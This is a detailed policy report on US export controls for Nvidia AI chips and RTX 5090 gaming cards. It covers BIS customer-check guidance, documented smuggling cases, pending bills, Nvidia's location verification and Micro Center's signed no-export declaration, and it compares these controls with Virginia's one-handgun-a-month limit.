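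Even a perfect count of servers doesn't show who is using them. According to a New York Times investigation reported by heise online, Megaspeed, a Singapore company with Chinese roots, bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips. It allegedly sent some of them to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Chinese customers could use them over the internet. Inspectors would find all of those chips in place. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed but had not reached a conclusion, and Nvidia said it was not aware of anything illegal.

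If the same 8,000 processors were in gaming cards, they could be spread across 8,000 homes. At one hour per visit, including travel, one inspector would need about four years to count them all. A random sample would be much quicker, but the inspector would have no right to enter, and some people would refuse simply because they didn't want a stranger in their home. A missing card would also mean much less than a missing server, because the owner might have legally sold it for cash without asking the buyer's name.

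## Know-your-customer duties for distributors, 2025 and 2026

Nobody can practically inspect gaming cards once they are in thousands of homes, so the best time to stop a diversion is before a distributor ships the order. American law forbids sellers to go ahead with a sale when they know an illegal export is about to follow, but it doesn't prescribe a customer check for RTX 5090s. Since May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also offered advice on spotting buyers who may be planning to divert AI chips.

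### What counts as knowing

A seller can break the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without being certain of a customer's plans, because BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. According to NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog, the standard has been in the EAR since 1996 and since 1988 in American anti-bribery law, where it matters most for companies whose agents pay bribes on their behalf. A distributor is in a similar position because someone else commits the illegal act out of its sight.

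BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives a procedure for applying the standard. A seller starts by looking for red flags in the information it receives in the normal course of business. If there are none, it can generally believe what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If there is one, the seller has to ask about the goods' use, user and destination. It can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should refuse the sale or give BIS the facts and wait.

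A seller can't avoid liability by telling sales staff to discourage customers from mentioning where the goods are going. BIS calls this self-blinding and would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm. If a salesperson learns that a customer's cards are going to Shenzhen, the distributor may be liable even if its compliance department never heard about it.

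The risk of punishment is still fairly low. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, according to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company actually knew of a violation, but is reportedly reluctant to do so. Grunewald and Fist argue that companies therefore have an incentive to do the minimum and learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. A distributor that sells only within the United States faces even less risk, because it exports nothing itself and a case against it would normally depend on showing what it knew.

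### The advice of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS published 11 red flags for AI chips and checks that sellers should make. The same day, it announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to require licences for such chips worldwide. Distributors already knew many of the red flags from earlier advice about chips going to Russia and Iran, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The newer ones concern unusual buying patterns since 2022 and customers without the facilities to train AI models.

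BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers products that meet or exceed the main export thresholds. These include the RTX 5090, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 6,704 is well above the limit of 4,800. But BIS evidently wrote the guidance with servers in mind, since several of its points concern data centres and their power supply.

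BIS treats a home address as a red flag only if the customer names no other place of use and orders more than would make sense for personal use. A distributor should therefore question an order for forty RTX 5090s to a house, but need not question a single card. BIS also lists an unknown delivery or installation address, a company with little or no online presence, and an address that matches or resembles that of a blacklisted organisation. Another red flag is a consignee with no obvious need for many AI chips, such as a mail centre or freight forwarder.

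The red flags about past purchases work badly for gaming cards. BIS is wary of customers who received no exports of advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began, and of those who received far more afterwards. This makes sense for data-centre chips, because smugglers may have set up a company to get round the controls. But the RTX 4090, the first GeForce card above today's threshold, did not go on sale until October 2022, so a dealer who had sold only gaming cards for twenty years would have no earlier purchases of controlled chips.

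BIS recommends checking when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order suits its business. The seller should warn the customer that the goods need a licence for certain countries and ask for a signed end-user certification. BIS suggests that the certification include the delivery and installation addresses, the location of the parent company's headquarters, and whether the customer will use, stock or resell the goods. A reseller should name its next customer.

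The customer would promise in this certification to comply with the EAR and not to supply the chips for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This is narrower than a promise to keep the goods in the country, such as the one Micro Center introduced for RTX 5090 buyers in 2026. BIS's suggested contents also don't include serial numbers, so a distributor could follow the advice completely and still be unable to tell which customer received a card that is found in Shenzhen.

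### What is binding, and on whom

According to *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, skipping the recommended checks is not a violation in itself, but BIS could treat the omission as wilful avoidance of the facts, which would count as knowledge if an illegal export followed. Skipping the checks might also increase the penalty. The size of the legal risk depends on how suspicious the order looks.

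| What the seller does | Legal status | Does it apply to a sale within the United States? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses a sale when it knows an illegal export is about to follow | Binding | Yes |
| Asks questions when it notices a red flag | BIS calls this a duty, and failing to ask can help prove knowledge | Yes |
| Asks new customers for an end-user certification | Advice | Yes, BIS mentions domestic customers |
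| Checks a new customer's age and owners | Advice | Yes, but BIS is most concerned about customers abroad |
| Asks a data centre to confirm that it can run the equipment | Advice | Mainly relevant to exports |
| Records which serial number went to which customer | Not part of the May 2025 advice | No |

The May 2025 advice also goes further than BIS's older procedure, which lets a seller with no reason for suspicion take the customer's word. BIS now wants sellers to check new customers and ask for certifications before any red flag appears. A shop selling one card over the counter to a gamer would normally have nothing to investigate, but an order for thirty cards from a home address gives it a clear reason to ask what they are for.

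### An order for 200 cards

Suppose a distributor in California receives an order for 200 RTX 5090s from a new customer in Houston that describes its business as "AI services". At the American prices of September 2026, the order is worth about $1 million. The distributor looks into the customer and finds several things that could indicate diversion, all of which could also have an innocent explanation:

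| What the distributor finds | Possible innocent explanation | Useful next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company is eight months old | Many AI firms are new | Ask for its business licence and its owners' names |
| Its website has a single page | It has few customers so far | Ask what work it does and for whom |
| It wants delivery to a freight forwarder | Its own building can't receive pallets | Ask for the installation address and offer to deliver there |
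| It has ordered 200 loose cards and no servers | It builds its own machines | Ask who will assemble them and where the other parts are coming from |

The best question for a distributor to ask may be how the buyer will power the cards. An RTX 5090 can draw 575 watts, so 200 of them can draw 115 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the machines. An ordinary office can't easily supply that much power or remove the heat, so a genuine operator should be able to produce a lease or a contract with a data centre, and the distributor can then call the landlord to confirm it. BIS's advice to give extra scrutiny to data centres of 10 megawatts or more would not help with an order this size, because it would take more than 17,000 cards to reach that level.

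The distributor can probably go ahead if the landlord confirms the lease, but should cancel the order if the customer stops answering. The hardest case is a customer who says the cards are for resale. BIS would like to know the next buyer's name, but an honest reseller may not have a buyer yet, or may fear that the distributor will approach the buyer directly.

The data-centre ban in Nvidia's driver licence complicates this, because it gives even an honest American AI company a reason to be vague about where it will install the cards. Its answers would then sound much like a smuggler's. A distributor trying to prevent illegal exports would do better to explain that it is asking about the cards' destination and doesn't enforce Nvidia's licence.

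### What a prepared smuggler can get past

The advice works best against buyers who haven't prepared answers. Grunewald and Fist retell a case that the news site The Information reconstructed from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers, Nvidia employees and distributors. A company in eastern China wanted to buy about 2,400 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local shell company with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre, where the chips stayed for some weeks in case Nvidia sent an inspector. They were then sent on to China.

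Most of the checks that BIS later recommended would probably not have stopped this order. The company placing it had a website and an installation address, and the data centre could perhaps have confirmed that it had enough power. An inspector who came early would have found the chips in place. The company's recent incorporation was a better clue, and a search for its real owners might have exposed the Chinese buyer. But a broker could use an older company, and could make the real owners much harder to find by naming a local person as the owner on paper.

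Refusals such as Nvidia's rejection of three alleged server smugglers are good evidence that screening can work, but they don't show how many smugglers it misses. Those smugglers usually become known only if an investigator finds them by other means.

Buying gaming cards also takes much less preparation. The Malaysian broker had to make a $120 million order for data-centre chips look plausible, while a trader can pose as a small PC builder, order 20 RTX 5090s and repeat the order with other distributors.

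### Stronger duties for the whole chain

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They extrapolate from press reports and other public data, mostly about data-centre chips, and stress that the estimate is uncertain. They want chip companies and distributors to strengthen their customer checks and require the same of the firms they sell to. The companies would share their plans confidentially with BIS, which would periodically verify compliance and could examine records of past checks.

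Passing the duty down the chain is sensible because Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the AI chip market, by Grunewald and Fist's estimate, and could refuse to supply partners that don't cooperate. An industry association says some chip companies already verify addresses, ban resale in their contracts and audit their distributors, but it didn't say which companies do what. Grunewald and Fist doubt that these measures will greatly reduce smuggling, because most of it probably takes place after distributors have sold the chips. The same is probably true of gaming cards, which may change hands several more times.

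They also propose that anyone who moves more than 100 items with the export classification 4A090 to or within a foreign country, or transfers them to or from a foreign owner, should have to tell BIS within a month. This classification covers computers and circuit boards that contain controlled chips, so it could include gaming cards above the threshold, depending on how the exporter classifies them. BIS would put the reports in a database and look for chips that had gone missing.

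Under this proposal, the California distributor would not have to report its sale to the Houston company, because no foreign company or place is involved. If the Houston company then sold all 200 cards to a buyer in Malaysia, it would have to report that sale. A smuggler would be unlikely to do so, but failing to report would itself be an offence, and perhaps easier to prove than knowledge of the cards' final destination. A smuggler could also stay within the limit by sending two batches of 100, unless BIS added them together.

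Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to reward people who report export violations. Their model is the SEC's programme for financial whistleblowers, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Rewards could help when a firm prefers not to know where its goods are going, because a salesperson who does know would have a reason to report it.

In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, demanded that the government enforce the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which has less to do with distributors than its name suggests. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, after the discovery that TSMC, a Taiwanese contract chipmaker, had unknowingly made chips for the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei. The order had come through another firm, Sophgo, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

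The rule requires companies that make chips for others, such as TSMC and Samsung, to find out who their customers really are. For an RTX 5090, that customer is already known to be Nvidia. The rule places no duty on MSI, a distributor or a shop. Its status is also disputed. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the two law firms describe that month's announcement as being about the AI Diffusion Rule. Moolenaar wrote that the announcement had "created ambiguity", which suggests that the foundry rule may still be in force.

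### Three bills about chip exports

Congress has considered several bills that would go beyond advice, and the Chip Security Act is the clearest on gaming cards. In *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill. This version would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had reached a forbidden country. Its definition of covered chips uses export classifications broad enough to include powerful gaming cards, but excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The requirement also doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.

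The Chip Security Act would exempt gaming chips from tracking, however powerful they are. This exclusion is wider than the one in the 2023 export rule, which still requires a licence to send a gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. An exporter could therefore need a licence to send an RTX 5090 to China but have no duty to track one sent to Malaysia.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar chipmakers from selling "Blackwell-calibre" products to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months. The RTX 5090 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a ban on the whole generation would cover it. But the bill targets chips more advanced than the H200, and the RTX 5090 has less than half the H200's TPP. A performance limit set above the H200 would exclude the gaming card, while one at the existing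 TPP threshold of 4,800 would include it. Congressional leaders had not released the agreed text by 4 December 2026, so it was still unclear whether the ban would cover the card.

The earlier GAIN AI Act would have made Nvidia and its rivals offer their powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) describes the products as "advanced artificial intelligence chips", so it is unclear whether the bill would have covered gaming cards. Even if it had, it would not have helped keep them in the country, because a trader in Texas who planned to send cards to Shenzhen would have been an American customer and would have been offered them before buyers in China.

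| Bill | What it would do | Are gaming cards covered? | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip Security Act | Require checks on the location of exported AI chips | No, in the June 2026 version | Leaders have agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for at least 18 months | Depends on the final definition | Leaders have agreed to include it in the defence bill |
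| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers priority | Unclear | Congress left it out of the defence bill in December 2025 |

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had been the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reported that he first signalled support for the measures on 3 December 2026. Faisal reported the next day that the full defence bill could appear within days. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so both chip bills had a good chance of becoming law, but neither was law yet.

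### The sale before the export

In the Houston example, the distributor sells the cards in California, the customer collects them from a freight forwarder in Texas, and someone then sends them abroad. The law requires the exporter to apply for a licence and declare the shipment, but here the exporter is the smuggler, and everyone who might have complied is no longer involved in the transaction.

Most of the newer proposals depend on a foreign connection. Grunewald and Fist's reporting duty applies only when there is a foreign owner or destination, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips abroad. As Faisal describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales to China and Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. None of these would make a distributor report that a new company in Houston had bought 200 RTX 5090s.

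This limit makes sense because most Americans who buy a gaming card will never export it, and a duty to report every sale would burden millions of them to catch a few traders. A duty to report only bulk sales would be much lighter, but BIS would have to add up orders that traders had split between distributors. Without a reporting duty, the federal government controls domestic sales mainly through the ban on knowingly helping an illegal export and the advice about red flags.

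### Cost and feasibility

Much of the tech industry opposed both the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the summer of 2026. Companies have practical reasons to resist stronger duties, since customer checks cost money and delay sales. A distributor that asks more questions than its competitors may lose customers to them. Manufacturers also know little about buyers several steps down the supply chain.

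Grunewald and Fist reply that the industry can afford it, pointing to Nvidia's net income of $30 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Large sellers probably already collect most of the information BIS would want, while small ones sell few enough chips to report by hand. Nvidia could also replace risky customers in Asia with American ones because US demand is so strong. This last reply is weaker for gaming cards, since some American customers may be traders who send the cards to Asia.

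Distributors, rather than Nvidia, pay for customer checks, and the cost as a share of the sale depends heavily on the size of the order. If checking a customer takes two hours of staff time at $50 an hour, the $100 cost is 0.01% of a $1 million order for 200 cards. It is 2% of the price of a single $5,000 card, which a shop would notice. A full check is therefore reasonable for bulk orders but hard to justify for every gamer.

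The government has limited resources too. Grunewald and Fist count only six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. The White House requested $313 million for BIS for the 2026 fiscal year, a 64% increase. Part of the extra money could pay for checks on whether companies follow their own procedures.

Some objections appear to have influenced the Chip Security Act. Huizenga's version doesn't direct the government to require a remote off switch, a block on using chips outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware. The Commerce Secretary could waive its requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness. Companies could also comply through regular inspections or sworn inventories instead of electronic tracking, if the Secretary approves.

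### How a chip can prove where it is

Electronic location verification usually works by measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a query from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to respond to a server there. Delaying the response could make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

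The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to answer for the chip. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is too imprecise to identify a building, but easily precise enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China.

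On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software combines server data with message delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no start date for the requirement.

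Nvidia said the change was meant "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said it would apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers. The rules address remote use of the kind alleged in the Megaspeed case, which location checks can't detect. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a new compliance chief would answer to Jensen Huang and to the board. Three days later, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China.

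The software could expose a neocloud that installs its chips in Malaysia and later ships them to China. It is less useful against a shell company that never installs the software, unless Nvidia compares its sales records with the list of chips that report to the system. Nvidia can press a neocloud that refuses to install it, because the neocloud will probably want more chips and technical support.

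The requirement doesn't extend to gaming cards, and if it did, Nvidia would have much less power over their owners. Someone who buys an RTX 5090 from a shop may never need anything more from Nvidia than driver updates. A card that stops responding could be in Shenzhen, in a drawer, or in a PC without an internet connection. Nvidia could build a location check into the driver, but skilled owners can modify the driver, as the Tsinghua researchers did.

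## Identity checks and no-export declarations at the shop counter, 2026

American online shops ran out of RTX 5090s two months before Nvidia announced location checks for overseas cloud companies. By early October at least one chain, Micro Center, was making buyers show photo ID and sign a promise that the card would stay in the United States. Purchase limits in earlier shortages had depended only on who the customer was, but Micro Center now also asked where the card would go and what it was for.

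### Prices after the stock ran out

The price had more than doubled by the summer and then rose faster. The 2026 figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* and TechSpot's *Buying an RTX 5090 from Micro Center now means signing a form*.

| Date | Price | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | $1,999 | Nvidia's launch price |
| June 2026 | $4,299 | Median price |
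| Early September 2026 | $5,199 | Lowest online price |
| 14 September 2026 | $6,449 | Newegg's cheapest listing |
| 2 October 2026 | Over $7,000 | What a card usually cost |

By mid-September, shops such as Newegg and Amazon had almost none of their own stock left, and only outside sellers on their sites still offered the card, some for $9,500 or more. These asking prices are weak evidence of what people paid, because some of the sellers looked unreliable. The seller offering the cheapest card on Newegg had a rating of 2.8 out of 5, and recent customers of an Amazon seller complained that their orders had never arrived. The shops' own stock is better evidence, because it ran out in less than a week, when the cheapest cards already cost more than $5,000.

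AI server builders were probably not the only cause. Khan reports in *GIGABYTE’s RTX 5090 AORUS Infinity Hits Micro Center At $5,299* that a memory chip shortage had already raised RTX 50 card prices by 20 to 30% within a couple of months. Gamers may also have hurried to buy before the price rose again, and some resellers may have held cards back.

The claim that server builders were buying RTX 5090s by the pallet rests partly on photographs that, as Amir warned, may be AI-generated. If they are fake, the claim could still be true, but it would have little public support. Distributors' order records could show whether it is true, but no distributor has published any.

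The claim makes economic sense. The Tsinghua researchers estimate that an RTX 5090 costs $0.31 an hour over five years. Paying $5,000 more for the card adds about $0.11 an hour if it runs continuously. The total of $0.42 is still about half the $0.85 an hour at which, on their figures, an H200 would be equally good value. A server builder could therefore keep buying at prices that few gamers would pay.

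Buying a pallet of RTX 5090s for an American server room is not an export offence, although it may breach Nvidia's driver licence. The buyer could sign Micro Center's declaration truthfully, because the form allows business use in the United States. If domestic server builders caused the shortage, a promise not to export the cards would not relieve it.

### What the buyer fills in

The form became public when Reddit user Krothic posted a photograph of it. Krothic had bought a PowerSpec Ai90, a desktop PC with an RTX 5090, at Micro Center's store in Tustin, California. The form is headed "advanced computing product purchaser declaration", according to TechRadar's *Micro Center reportedly now makes you fill out a form*.

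Niederste-Berg reports that Micro Center's form covers both loose cards and complete PCs. According to TechSpot, a PC with an RTX 5090 is often cheaper than the card alone. A trader could therefore avoid a form required only for loose cards by buying PCs, as one reportedly did in Taiwan in 2024.

凤凰网's *离大谱！买RTX 5090要签保证书* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Phoenix, goes through the form's fields. Each could be useful to the shop or to an investigator, but a dishonest buyer has an easy answer to most of them:

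| What the buyer provides | How it could help | How a dishonest buyer could get round it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full legal name, home address and government-issued photo ID | Identifies the person at the counter | Send someone else |
| Phone number and email address | Could reveal several buyers who share a contact | Use new ones |
| The end user, if someone else | Brings gifts and company purchases into the open | Leave it blank |
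| Where the product will be installed | Could reveal a freight forwarder, or many cards at one address | Give a home address |
| Intended use | Could prompt a question if it doesn't fit the buyer | Write "gaming" |
| A promise that the product will stay in the United States | Warns the buyer and leaves a signed record | Break it |

Staff can check the photo ID on the spot, and they scan the buyer's driving licence. They must take most other answers on trust unless they delay the sale.

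The form's central rule is "NO EXPORT - NO EXCEPTIONS", which Morales also quotes in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (2026). Micro Center will not sell to anyone who plans to take or send the product out of the country, whatever the destination. The form does not mention China, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *Loja nos EUA obriga cliente a assinar termo concordando em não exportar* (2026), a Brazilian report based on the Tom's Hardware report.

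Micro Center's no-export declaration is much stricter than American export law, which requires a licence to send an RTX 5090 to China and dozens of other countries, but not to Germany or Canada. A German student in California could lawfully take a PC containing the card home after graduating, but would break the promise to Micro Center. A blanket ban is easier for shops to apply because sales staff don't have to know which countries need a licence or judge whether a customer's travel plans are genuine.

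The declaration is less clear about resale. Its list of forbidden acts includes reselling and transferring the product. 凤凰网's headline treats this as a ban on resale, while TechSpot's description suggests that it covers only sales that take the product out of the United States. Even on the narrower reading, a domestic reseller who hasn't yet found a customer can't truthfully sign, because the buyer must declare that the product is for their own use in the country, "or I have accurately identified the actual end user above".

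### How good the evidence is

At least seven websites in five languages covered the form, but their reports are all based on Krothic's photograph and the comments under it. Jornal 24 Horas reports that Micro Center had not answered questions from Tom's Hardware, and the company does not seem to have commented since. The form is very probably real, because the photograph shows a detailed document and other buyers described similar demands at other locations. It is less certain that every Micro Center store uses it, or uses it in the same way.

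The store manager told Krothic that the procedure was two days old, so it would have started at the end of September. Federal prosecutors had announced the charges against Greg Lui about a week before the reports appeared. Lui's company and ALX Solutions were both in the Los Angeles area, as is Tustin. Micro Center may have been reacting to the Lui case, although nobody has alleged that either company bought cards from the chain. The price rise could also explain the procedure, since scarce cards attract all kinds of traders.

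Micro Center may not have been the first retailer to use such a form. According to 凤凰网, one Reddit commenter recalled filling in a similar but longer one at a different retailer in the summer of 2025. That would have been soon after BIS published its advice on AI chips in May 2025, and a retailer's lawyers could well have drafted a form in response. But this is one person's recollection of an unnamed shop, and no other chain appears to have published a similar declaration.

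Another commenter said that Micro Center refuses to sell an RTX 5090 to anyone who has ever bought one there, and a second reported the same experience. If they are right, the limit is one card per customer for life, far stricter than the limit of one per household every 30 days that Micro Center dropped in April 2022. Buying 96 cards would take 96 different people. A gamer whose first card failed couldn't buy another there either. Two comments can't show whether this is the chain's policy or a decision by individual managers, who might have been trying to spread a small delivery among more customers.

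### The missing serial number

Reports conflict on whether Micro Center can trace a particular card to its buyer. In HardverFokusz's Hungarian report *Exporttilalom* (2026), the Tustin manager says the hardware can be traced by serial number. But 凤凰网 and Jornal 24 Horas point out that the form has no space for a serial number.

Both could be right. If staff scan the box at the till, the receipt can link the serial number to the sale and the scanned licence can link the sale to a name, so Micro Center would not need the number on the form. PowerSpec is also Micro Center's own brand of PC, so the chain could record which card went into each machine when it built them. However, the manager's remark that cards are traceable reached HardverFokusz through a customer's post, and the manager may have made it mainly to discourage smugglers.

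The declaration is much less useful if the till does not record the card's serial number. An investigator who found an RTX 5090 in Shenzhen could ask Micro Center for everyone who had signed the form, but would get hundreds or thousands of names with nothing to connect any of them to that card. Adding a line for the serial number to the form would solve this.

### What a signature changes

No federal law appears to require the declaration. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) describes it as following federal guidance against diversion, which is advisory. Some of the form's contents, including the place of installation, also appear in the end-user certification that BIS suggests. Micro Center has added the photo ID and a ban on all exports. It also asks customers buying a single machine to complete the form, though BIS would not normally consider them suspicious.

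The manager reportedly also said that buyers take on criminal liability by signing. This is misleading, because a shop's form can't create criminal liability. Someone who knowingly sends an RTX 5090 to China without a licence breaks export law whether or not they signed. Breaking a promise to Micro Center is, on its own, at most a civil matter, and the chain would struggle to show that it had lost money, since it received the full price.

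The signature could still help a prosecutor. Criminal penalties for exporters apply only to wilful violations, and a gamer could plausibly claim not to have known that a card sold over the counter was restricted. That claim is harder to believe from someone who signed a page with "NO EXPORT" on it. The evidence would be stronger if the form also told buyers that export law requires a licence, because they might otherwise think "NO EXPORT" was only the shop's rule.

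Proving that a buyer lied is harder. A buyer who meant to keep the PC and sold it abroad a year later broke a promise but did not make a false statement when signing. The evidence of a lie is much stronger if the card turns up in Shenzhen a week after the sale, or if the buyer's phone contains a message arranging its delivery there.

The form probably deters straw buyers more than the traders who hire them. Before, a student paid $200 to buy a card for a stranger could think of it as an ordinary errand. Now the shop scans the student's licence, and the student must then name the stranger as the end user or sign a false statement. The trader's name appears nowhere, but the trader now depends on more people who have something to fear. If each straw buyer independently has a 1% chance of talking to investigators, there is an 87% chance that at least one out of 200 will.

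Micro Center may benefit most from the form. If a card is later smuggled, the signed promise is good evidence that the shop did not know about the plan. But a shop that collects declarations without reading them may be in a worse position than one that collects none, because the forms can contain red flags. If 20 buyers in a month give the same installation address, BIS could reasonably ask why nobody at Micro Center compared the forms it had on file.

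### After the card leaves the shop

TechSpot asks what happens if a thief takes the PC and it ends up abroad, or if the buyer sells it years later to someone who exports it. In either case, the records would lead investigators to a buyer who had kept the promise not to export it. The buyer could help by giving them the next owner's name, if they know it, or a police report of the theft.

A smuggler could give the same explanations. If a buyer claims to have sold the card to a stranger in a car park, an investigator would have to disprove it with other evidence, such as payment records or messages. That explanation is believable from one buyer, but not from 15 who all bought their cards in the same month. So even weak records could be useful against a large operation if an investigator can combine them.

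The second owner has promised Micro Center nothing and may never have heard of the form. Export law still applies to that person, but the signed declaration doesn't help show what they knew. A seller could pass on the warning, for example by including a copy of the form with the PC, but few private sellers are likely to.

The processor can also leave the country without the rest of the card. In TweakTown's *Redditor buys RTX 5090 for around $4,000 from Amazon* (2026), a customer paid an outside seller $4,193 for a used Asus RTX 5090 and received little more than the cooler, with no processor or circuit board. The seller's record would still show an ordinary sale of an RTX 5090 within the United States. Someone who had signed Micro Center's declaration could similarly remove the processor, send it abroad and keep a card that still looks complete.

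### Buyers' reactions

TechRadar reports that some people who commented on the form welcomed it because they thought it would stop scalpers, while others called it annoying or pointless.

The supporters have a reasonable case. The identity check lets Micro Center recognise repeat customers, and the awkward wording on resale may put off some scalpers too. The no-export promise does not help their case, because scalpers who sell to other Americans export nothing.

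Restricting who can buy may work well, judging by the US Navy Exchange, a chain of shops for service members. According to HotHardware's *Trying To Score A GeForce RTX 5090?*, the Exchange had Nvidia's own version at the $1,999 list price when most RTX 5090s at Micro Center cost about $3,000. One customer paid about $1,900 after promotions. But the Exchange can turn away nearly everyone, while Micro Center sells to the public and can only limit how often each person buys.

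Critics who call the form pointless argue that a smuggler willing to break export law will readily lie to a shop. This is probably true of the organisers, but it is less convincing for a student hired for $200, or for a gamer who did not know that posting the card to a friend in Shenzhen was illegal. For the gamer, a clear warning without an identity check might work almost as well.

### The privacy cost

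An honest customer buying one computer from Micro Center now gives the shop a home address, a phone number, an email address and a scan of a driving licence. The scan includes the customer's date of birth and licence number, which are useful to identity thieves. Burglars with a stolen copy of the forms would also know which homes contain a graphics card worth $7,000.

California allows businesses to electronically scan a driving licence and keep the data only for certain purposes. One of these is preventing fraud and misrepresentation, so Micro Center may have a good legal argument for the scan. The company does not seem to have explained publicly how long it keeps the scans, who can see them or whether it uses them for anything else.

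The check is also harder for people without an American licence. During an earlier shortage, steelaw asked in *acceptable ID for purchase of gpu* whether a foreign passport or national identity card would do. The reply was that any photo ID with a current address should work, which rules out many passports. A foreign student can be a lawful customer, but staff worried about exports to China may be tempted to judge the student by nationality or appearance. Asking every buyer for the same documents reduces that risk if staff apply the rule evenly.

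Micro Center could collect less personal data without making cards harder to trace. Staff could check the buyer's photo ID, write down the buyer's name and the card's serial number, and return the ID without scanning it. Investigators could then link the buyer to the card, which the present form doesn't allow, and a data thief would get much less information.

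## How much of a card's route sales records can show

No published study seems to have tested whether purchase limits or customer checks reduce the smuggling of gaming cards. But researchers have measured the effects of similar controls on handguns and cold medicines, and the European Commission has reviewed controls on chemicals that can be used to make bombs. This work is only an analogy for graphics cards, but it gives some idea of what to expect from a purchase limit, a logbook or a duty to report.

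### One handgun a month

Until July 1993, customers in Virginia could buy as many handguns as they liked from a licensed dealer. The state then introduced a limit of one handgun a month because, according to The Virginian-Pilot, it had become known as a main supplier of illegal guns to the north-east.

In 1996 Weil and Knox, in *Effects of limiting handgun purchases on interstate transfer of firearms*, tested the limit with federal trace records, which show where and when a dealer sold a gun that police later recovered. They took 14,606 guns from Virginia and other south-eastern states and compared those sold in the four years before the limit with those sold in the 21 months after it:

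| Where police recovered the guns | Virginia's share, sold before the limit | Virginia's share, sold after the limit | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anywhere in the United States | 27% (3,201 of 11,876) | 19% (519 of 2,730) | 0.64 |
| New York, New Jersey, Connecticut, Rhode Island and Massachusetts | 34.8% (1,103 of 3,169) | 15.5% (142 of 919) | 0.34 |

The odds ratio compares Virginia's guns with those from the other south-eastern states. Before the limit, police in the north-east traced 53 guns to Virginia for every 100 they traced to those states. After it, they traced 18 for every 100, about a third as many. Comparing states also accounts for the guns' ages. A gun from 1995 had less time to turn up at a crime scene than one from 1990, but this was equally true of guns from Virginia and Georgia.

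However, a share can't show whether fewer guns reached the north-east. If guns from the neighbouring states kept arriving at the same rate, the fall in Virginia's share means the total from the region dropped by about 23%. If traffickers replaced every missing Virginia gun with one from another state, the total did not drop. The published figures fit both possibilities. Weil worked for the Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, which campaigned for gun control, so the result suited the organisation, though the counts came from a federal database.

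Gaming cards, like handguns, last for years, carry serial numbers and are legal to resell. But American gun dealers must record the serial number and buyer of every gun, and computer shops have no such duty for cards. Card traders can also switch sources more easily, because they can buy in Osaka or Taipei, while a gun trafficker who gave up on Virginia needed another American state with loose rules. However, there are fewer card models to track. Only two GeForce cards exceed the main export threshold, both with Nvidia processors, whereas handguns come in many makes and models.

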